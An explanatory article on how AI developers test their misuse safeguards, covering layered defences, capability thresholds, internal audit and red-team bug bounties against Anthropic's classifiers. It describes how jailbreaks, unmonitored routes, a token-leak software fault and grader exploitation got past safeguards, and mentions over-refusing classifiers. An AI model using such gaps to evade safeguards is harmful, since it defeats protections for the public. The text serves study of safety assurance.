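# How AI companies check that their own safety controls work

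## What safeguards and control tests are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write computer code. Many now also carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Much of the knowledge that makes them useful to a chemist, a virologist or a network administrator would also help someone make a nerve agent, grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore put safeguards around their models. A safeguard, or control, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or checking who holds an account.

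A control test checks whether a safeguard is well designed and runs as designed. The term comes from auditing. An auditor who wants to know whether a firm pays only genuine invoices will usually test the rule that two people must approve each payment, rather than recheck every invoice. In AI, the companies that build the safeguards also do much of the testing. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all set up in-house systems for this testing.

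### The layers of protection against misuse

Developers assume that any one safeguard will sometimes fail, so they stack several, an approach known as defence in depth. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described one such stack in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* and a companion document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, both released with the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

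The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It is inexpensive and works wherever the model runs, but it is easy to get round. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that effective universal jailbreaks against most models' refusal training were public and widely known.

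Classifiers are separate models that read what the user sends and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material. To build its classifiers, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but relate to weapons. It then had a model generate artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on those. In an October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in the public history of its policy, the output classifier updates its score while the answer is still being written, so the user waits less. Every classifier makes two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A company can usually lower one by letting the other rise, so catching more harmful cases can mean blocking a biology student's homework question.

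A classifier can cover much less than its name suggests. Anthropic's policy groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, but the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons at launch, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote. Refusal training and the other baseline measures still applied to requests about chemical weapons.

Account checks and restricted access help people who have a good reason to request information that a classifier would block, as a laboratory working on vaccines may need to do. Anthropic vets such organisations for legitimacy, basic security and a record of following its rules, then exempts them from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor them. Anyone who steals an exempt customer's credentials could use the exemption too, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys. Access matters even more in cybersecurity,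 where a defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw in a system may type the same request. A company can also use account checks to ban a user whose requests keep setting off alarms.

Some misuse will get past all of this, and a later review of the logs may find it. A monitor that reads conversations afterwards can be larger and more accurate than a real-time classifier, which has to be fast. But the answer has already gone out by then, and rules on privacy and data retention limit what the monitor may read. Under the 2024 plan, a small, inexpensive model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Log review also tests the real-time classifiers, because it lets Anthropic estimate how often they miss something harmful or block something harmless.

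The last layer is the response to a jailbreak after someone finds it. The company may learn of the jailbreak from its logs, from people hired to monitor criminal forums, or from a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers then have a language model write many variations on the attack and retrain the classifier on them. According to Anthropic, building the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, but deploying it can take days. Counting from when someone notices the jailbreak, the company expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days and allowed weeks to months for attacks that need a new kind of defence.

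These layers are meant mainly to block universal jailbreaks, which could give someone dangerous help over many exchanges. Anthropic chose this focus because experts it consulted thought that a person without much training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon of the kind in question. The company stated that the new measures were not meant to stop someone extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the formula of a known nerve agent. A screenshot of a chatbot revealing one such fact is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards have failed. However, Anthropic conceded that a novice might get a usable plan in a short exchange and carry it out without further help, and that its protection against that case was weaker.

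### Capability thresholds

Heavy safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, and a weak model hardly needs them. Companies therefore match the strength of their safeguards to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

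A model that crosses this line must have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections instead of the baseline ASL-2 protections. ASL-3 includes a deployment standard, which covers misuse by users, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both are needed because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any classifier.

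Under this policy, Anthropic must show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4. The model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had fallen well short of CBRN-3 but had improved on some test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model. Opus 4 then did clearly better on several of those tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had still not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it turned on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and reserved the right to turn them off if further tests showed they were not needed.

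Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The 2026 version still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels. A model at the "High" level may not be released to users until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines High as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws nobody has yet patched, or to give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. (Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no fixed threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk.) In August 2026,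 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presented preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. Companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them, and OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

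People who ask whether a model is safe may be asking what it could do with its safeguards off, whether the safeguards still work under attack, or whether they are running everywhere. Each question needs its own test, and you can infer very little about the others from a good answer to one.

Testers remove a model's refusal training before measuring what it can do, because a model that refuses to answer may seem less capable than it is. Anthropic requires this in its policy because it assumes that jailbreaks and theft of the model are both possible. The results indicate how strong the safeguards need to be, but not whether they work.

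Companies test whether their safeguards hold by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Under Anthropic's deployment standard, protections should be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, which simple tests don't cover. Kumari describes Anthropic research from November 2026 on two limits of such tests: a model may refuse a request at first but give way after several follow-up questions, and a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on a test of refusals despite being useless. An average score can also hide a consistent weakness. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests may miss a random 5%, or it may miss every request that uses one particular trick. Only in the second case could an attacker keep using the trick to get the series of answers that a weapons project would need.

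Coverage is probably the easiest of the three subjects to neglect. A company may offer the same model through its own app, an interface for programmers and other firms' cloud services, and someone has to connect the safeguards on every route and keep them connected. Anthropic committed to keep testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across its products. It also considered the possibility that its output classifiers could go down while the model kept answering harmful questions. It would treat such a period as similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak was circulating, and it expected such periods to be rare.

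Safeguards sometimes have gaps in coverage. By arrangement with OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent months in 2025 attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the institute found, among other problems, configuration faults that let malicious content go in or come out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these faults by changing the product's configuration. A better classifier would not have helped, because the content never triggered it.

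The same exercise shows how the questions get mixed up. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, turned off certain protections during testing and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. This is a sensible way to find the weak part of a stack, but as OpenAI pointed out, an attack that succeeds with account bans off may be far harder for an outsider who faces them. Anyone reading a test result therefore has to know which safeguards were on. Claims about coverage need the same care. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its most advanced models across "most" internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools. How reassuring that is depends on what happens in the settings it doesn't monitor.

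### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would do its job if it ran as intended, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it does run as intended, everywhere and all the time.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests where it runs, and that it runs on 90% of a company's traffic. Suppose also that 1,000 harmful requests arrive, spread evenly over the traffic. The classifier sees 900 of them and catches 855. It misses 45, and another 100 never pass through it. The overall catch rate is

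0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

Of the 145 requests that get through, 100 never reach the classifier. Improving the classifier to catch 99% of the requests it checks would raise the total caught to 891. Connecting the existing classifier to the remaining traffic would raise it to 950.

Attackers, however, do not spread their requests evenly across routes. The classifier's catch rate should therefore be multiplied by the share of *harmful* requests that pass through it, and the share of all traffic is only a stand-in for that number. If half the harmful requests take the uncovered route, the overall catch rate falls to 47.5%. If the route becomes widely known and all of them take it, the rate falls to zero, while the company's records still correctly show that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks and covers 90% of traffic. Red-teamers who attack only the main product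 would not find the gap.

Anthropic's 2025 policy applies the auditors' idea unevenly. To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". The deployment standard, which covers misuse, includes no such audit. It includes monitoring and documents showing that the safeguards also meet the standard on partners' systems, and the policy adds a yearly re-approval of all the safeguards. Anthropic says the documents on partners' systems exist but keeps them confidential. In 2025, outsiders could therefore read a good deal about how hard the classifiers were to beat, but little about where they were running.

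### The kinds of evidence

A company that wants to know whether its safeguards work can draw on several sources.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Capability tests with safeguards off | How much harm the model could assist if every protection failed |
| Human red teams and bug bounties | How much skill and time an attack took the people who tried |
| Automated tests | How a safeguard performs on large sets of known attacks, and whether a new version does better than the old one |
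| Configuration checks and samples of live traffic | Whether the safeguard is running on each route to the model |
| Monitoring logs and incident records | Which failures have happened in real use, as far as anyone noticed them |
| Outside evaluators | Whether people who did not build the safeguards find the same strengths and faults |
| Testimony of staff | Whether daily practice matches the written policy |

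## Who does the checking in company policy, audit theory and law

Auditors prefer internal verification, in which a safeguard is checked by people in the company who didn't build it. These people gather the evidence in this table and decide what it shows, even though the engineers who built the safeguard know it best.

One reason is that an engineer who did not think of some kind of attack when designing a classifier will probably not think of it when writing the test either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators can come up with new ways to probe a system, and OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using them.

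Builders also have a stake in the result. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that researchers and engineers have strong incentives to release models quickly, and may play down a worrying result without noticing that they are doing it. Early safety policies made this worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each undertook to pause if their safeguards were too weak for a model's abilities, and a pause would cost so much that everyone involved had a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in 2024 that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to keep up with rivals, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. (Apollo tests other companies' models, so he has a stake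 in the matter too.)

Even honest and imaginative builders can overestimate a control if they work towards a known test. Suppose a team has 200 test prompts and keeps retraining its classifier until it blocks 196 of them, or 98%. The classifier may have become better at recognising dangerous requests in general, or only at recognising those 200. A second team can find out by writing new prompts, keeping them secret from the first team, and testing the classifier on them. If it blocks only 80% of the secret prompts, the 98% was partly a result of retraining against the known ones. Schuett mentions in a footnote that a separate team might run such "assurance evaluations" before a release, using prompts that the developers have not seen.

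A withheld test set has to be fairly large. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests will block all of 300 randomly chosen harmful requests about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 withheld prompts is decent evidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of requests of that kind, but it is not evidence about other kinds. Once the testers tell the builders which prompts got through and the builders retrain the classifier on them, someone has to write new prompts.

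### The Three Lines Model

The standard way for large companies outside AI to divide this work is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. The first line is the operating teams, which make the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who help the operating teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, a team within the company that is independent of management and reports to the board on whether risk controls work. Outside auditors and regulators are even more independent. According to Schuett, most listed companies use the model, and it is particularly popular in finance, though it has critics.

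Internal audit makes up for a weakness in how boards get information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives, who may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. In a company with all three lines, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust those reports.

In an AI company, the researchers who train a model and the engineers who build its classifiers are first-line staff. OpenAI's (2025) summary of its safety work also lists platform safety teams, which write usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against abuse. These teams seem to be first-line too, since they operate controls daily. OpenAI's preparedness team, which measured dangerous capabilities, did second-line work. OpenAI has since dissolved that team, according to a *Financial Times* report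 relayed by Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*. A red team that answers to a research or product executive is also second-line, however good it is at finding faults, because the executive who reads its reports first may want the model released.

The third line, internal audit, is harder to find. Schuett saw no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee as of 2024. He relied on public information and acknowledged that the companies might have such teams under other names or without having announced them.

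### The argument for internal audit

Schuett thinks a third line could do several things that the other two are badly placed to do. Internal auditors could examine how a company chooses its evaluations, in case it has left a danger untested. They could sit in on discussions of the results and object to interpretations that merely suit the company. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety policy in practice or only meets its formal requirements.

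Internal audit would report all this directly to the board. Schuett gives OpenAI as a cautionary example. In November 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of them then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed, but the episode at least shows that what a board knows can matter a great deal.

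He also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous, but whose manager wants to release it anyway, could go to someone independent of management who is still bound by the company's confidentiality rules. Internal auditors do not usually have this role.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and may arise because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. AI companies also differ from the companies studied, where auditors had established methods to apply.

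Schuett concedes three limits of internal audit, one of which is that it can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see Bard's mistakes at once, and they would find it much harder to see that a safeguard against bioweapons was weak. A fall in the share price is therefore not a reliable penalty for releasing a model too early.

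The second limit is capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so Schuett also wants outside auditors and independent red teams.

Internal audit also depends on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. For tests of safeguards, this lack of expertise is probably the most serious of the three limits, because an auditor who can't judge the quality of a red-team exercise will tend to confirm only that it took place. Schuett treats all three limits as problems for companies to manage, not as reasons to go without internal audit.

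### Four choices in setting one up

Schuett left open how an AI company should set up such a team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide that question into four choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they work and what they may see. The researchers draw on auditing standards and practice in other industries because they had no established AI audit team to study.

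Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or how the company makes decisions. The ratings in the table are the judgement of Gomez and colleagues.

| Level of audit | What the auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid and classifiers hold up under attack | Fast | High | High |
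| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live use | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make release decisions with the right information | Slowly | Low | Low |

The cheapest kind of audit, which checks a company's policies and records, is also the easiest for an unsafe company to pass. Equifax, an American credit-rating company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An audit of the model can measure how often a classifier fails under attack, but it may miss traffic that never reaches the classifier. An audit of the surrounding systems is the most likely of the three to find that traffic.

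Choosing who employs the auditors is mostly a trade-off between secrecy and credibility. A company's own staff know its systems and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may distrust a company that audits itself. A safety engineer who moves into audit may also check controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An external provider can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consultancy or tools. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive sets the plan and brings in outside specialists.

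Choosing how often to audit is difficult in AI because the models change so fast. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so three new models could come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would take up much of the time of the safety staff whose work is being checked. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the gap between releases, and gives only limited assurance.

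Automated auditing is faster, because software can examine logs and settings all the time. It suits coverage checks well, since a program could continually verify that every route to a model passes through the classifier. But someone then has to check the program, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the danger of an infinite regress.

The last choice, access, determines which of the previous section's questions an auditor can answer. Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from organisation charts, policies and written procedures. To judge whether it runs as designed, they need interviews, incident records, logs and sometimes the model itself. For example, audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production found that the company systematically failed to follow its documented procedures, which auditors could not have learned from the documents alone.

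This is also the material an AI company least wants to share, because some of it would help a thief or an attacker. Companies can reduce the risk by giving brief, monitored access in a closed environment. OpenAI did something similar when it let Apollo Research examine the internal reasoning of two models, with limits on time and volume. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Gomez and colleagues think that auditors who can't get technical access should state that they offer only limited assurance.

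### Who tests, who reports and who decides

At OpenAI, the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, this group receives a Capabilities Report on what a new model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

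The group can't stop a release on its own. OpenAI's leadership has that power and may approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In the Three Lines Model, the group belongs in the second line. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, and OpenAI may commission outside tests of the safeguards, but the framework requires neither.

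The framework also doesn't specify how sure the group has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not stating a level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems fair, because the framework tells the group to look for evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk but lets the group decide what is sufficient. But any fixed pass mark would give the builders a known test to work towards.

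In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that takes place before a model moves from one stage of its life to the next. It wrote that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear which ones the group must see. The framework has changed more slowly than the models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still working on the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

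A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether risk managers follow the framework, and for an assessment of the framework itself at least once a year. The legal department oversees changes, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sees the important ones. The document does not mention internal audit. For information security, OpenAI uses outside auditors and certification, including SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accountant tests whether controls operated over a period of time. For misuse safeguards, the framework states that the company "may" seek expert review and stress tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy also provided for firmer checks on information security than on misuse safeguards.

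Anthropic has tried several ways of building disagreement into its safety work. Its Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, and according to Mint, part of the team head's job is to work out when a model is too dangerous to release. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team has the explicit task of showing by experiment how the company's own alignment strategies could fail. Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. An internal stress-testing team also wrote a review of the sabotage report that METR examined. This comes closer to internal audit than anything in OpenAI's published framework, because the staff are supposed to argue against the company's conclusions. However, the team looks at risks from the model's own behaviour, which are different from problems such as a weak classifier or an unprotected route to the model.

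The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, sit above the staff. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The approval power matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. The Trust's new powers do not include a veto over a release. Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it through a dedicated channel, which Anthropic widened in early 2026 to allow informal questions.

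Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind's checks. According to Kumari, the company runs automated safety evaluations alongside manual red-teaming by specialist teams, and its Gemini documentation reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately. Specialist teams should help with blind spots, but it is largely unclear from this whether they are independent of the developers or use withheld prompts. In 2024, Schuett described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles rather than managing risk as a whole.

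METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Meta, Microsoft and xAI all have safety policies with capability thresholds. xAI's policy relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold makes a bad result harder for an executive to explain away, but it also increases the temptation to train a model towards the benchmark. That strengthens the case for having a separate team test the model with its own questions.

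### What outside rules ask for

The most specific requirement is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under its eighth commitment, a company must assign and document responsibility for assessing whether its own processes for finding, reducing and monitoring systemic risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. This is close to what internal audit does, but the company may decide who does the work and how to organise it, so it could meet the commitment without creating a third line.

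According to OpenAI's response, the board of its Irish subsidiary provides oversight for European purposes. OpenAI also commits to drawing up and carrying out a corrective plan if a review finds that it has not followed its framework. It decides every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, relies more on publication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of its safety procedures under this law, and OpenAI must also publish transparency reports on its models and report critical safety incidents. The framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold, with deaths or grave injuries in the thousands or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A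 checker needs to know which document applies, because a risk can be well above the first threshold but below the second. Publication helps outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, but they also need a way to find out what it did.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that sets out voluntary steps. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. This wording gives companies considerable latitude, because an evaluator may test one model against one kind of attack, while an auditor would normally compare the company's conduct with agreed criteria. The field does not yet have uniform rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*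 reports that OpenAI has since cited the accord in explaining why it is admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff.

Schuett doubts voluntary measures will be enough. He thinks the law may eventually have to require AI companies to have internal audits, as European banking rules already do for banks.

### What a charter can't show

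Nearly all the evidence above comes from policies, which describe how checking is meant to work. A policy can establish that the Safety Advisory Group should receive a Safeguards Report, but other kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether the report was candid and whether the group had time to read it before the launch date.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for its own lapses and publishing them. But it also judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months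 to six. An auditor reporting to the board might have agreed with both decisions, but readers of the policy had only Anthropic's word that the risk was minimal.

In a much larger dispute, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. At the time, OpenAI had an advisory group, a board committee and a written procedure for raising concerns. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's charters can't prove or disprove it.

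## Tests by human red teams and bug bounties

Companies may have staff, contractors or outsiders in a bug bounty attack their safeguards to test them. Software companies had long paid outsiders to find ordinary security flaws, but in August 2024 none had a formal way to pay for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gave participants access to an unreleased safeguard.

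*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting test in unusual detail. Outsiders carried out the attacks, but most of the researchers worked for Anthropic, so the people who built the classifiers also set the questions and judged the answers.

### How a test works

Testers first choose a threat, which determines what counts as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues worried about non-experts who want help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such people need many answers and can't check them, so the researchers tested for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

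The testers then write forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues chose ten that would not reveal anything dangerous to the hundreds of people who would read them. This is a compromise, because a real weapon-maker's questions might be easier or harder to get answered. The ten questions varied widely in difficulty. Attackers got a passing answer to the hardest in only four reports, and to the easiest in more than 30.

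Anthropic received 800 applications from would-be attackers and invited 405 people, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. One of its models graded the applications. Knowledge of weapons, chemistry or biology was not a criterion. The researchers counted 183 people as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Pay rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report.

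Grading is difficult because a model can comply with a harmful request and still provide nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues put each question to an unguarded version of the model, which was trained to help but not to refuse. They used its answers to list the details that a full answer tends to contain. A language model then marked the answers each attacker obtained against the list, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the programme, attackers could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more.

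This method measures how detailed an answer is, which is not quite the same as how useful it is. When the researchers read the highest-scoring reports, they found that attackers had mostly exploited the marking scheme. Many answers contained a lot of the listed details but would have helped a weapon-maker much less than the unguarded model's answers.

Finally, the company repairs what the attackers broke and tests again, with new attacks as well as the old ones.

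### The first test and its cost

The participants sent in 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly for being invalid or off topic. No report passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

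The paper reports that attackers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers counted the periods in which each person was sending queries, then chose a period length that made the totals match the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Participants may have overstated their hours, so the true total could be lower.

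One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after each flag. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier. In the auditors' terms, the control had failed in operation rather than in design, but a real attacker would still have received the extra text.

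The programmer Simon Willison objected to the rule for success. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have an answer in the form of a simple model of a long project. Suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which matches the best participant's six out of ten. If every step needs a detailed answer, a ten-step project succeeds with probability

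0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

Their own version allows for partial answers and still suggests that the safeguards could cut the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude. But they call it illustrative, and it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who gets six answers out of ten can also look for the other four elsewhere, so I would not dismiss Willison's objection.

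Most of the protection seems to have come from the classifiers rather than the model's refusal training. The researchers ran a tenth of the attackers' queries against different set-ups. The unguarded model gave a passing harmful answer to about 16% of them, a low figure because many queries had drifted from the original question. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the inputs cut it to 2%, and adding a second on the outputs cut it to 0.5%.

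The prototype was far from practical to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The researchers then built a better version covering only chemical weapons, which refused just 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers and added 23.7% to computing costs. A version covering the original, wider range of weapons refused about 1.74%. But human attackers had spent their thousands of hours testing only the prototype, and the evidence for the improved classifiers came from automated tests.

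### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened the test to anyone for a week. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons and had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline, and it paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

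The first test had produced no universal jailbreak in a longer total time. The second test's different result is hard to explain because the demonstration had different classifiers, fewer questions, faster feedback and a wider pool of attackers. Prize money may also have mattered, since Anthropic announced it two days into the week and the first success came a few days later.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, although with real customers it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and patch the weakness those people had found. The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question.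 Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly, and it re-marked the work of two people who had stalled at the last question.

### Testing the classifiers for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used both tests as evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but neither had tested the classifiers that came with the model. In its deployment safeguards report, Anthropic warned that the new classifiers might be easier to bypass because they were smaller and designed to have a lower false-positive rate. The demonstration had also been about chemical weapons, while the new classifiers covered biological ones.

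Anthropic replayed the successful attacks from its earlier bounty against the release candidate, which blocked 98.3% of them. The previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1%. The release candidate also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that applied known jailbreaks to biology questions. Those examples used only 25 underlying questions, however, so they covered few subjects despite the wide range of attacks.

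To check the range of subjects the classifiers cover, Anthropic ran them on three other sets of questions. They blocked 64.6% of a public set of stand-in questions about weapons, 72.3% of a virology exam and 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning. The people who wrote the two public tests deliberately left out the most dangerous questions, which makes the lower figures less alarming.

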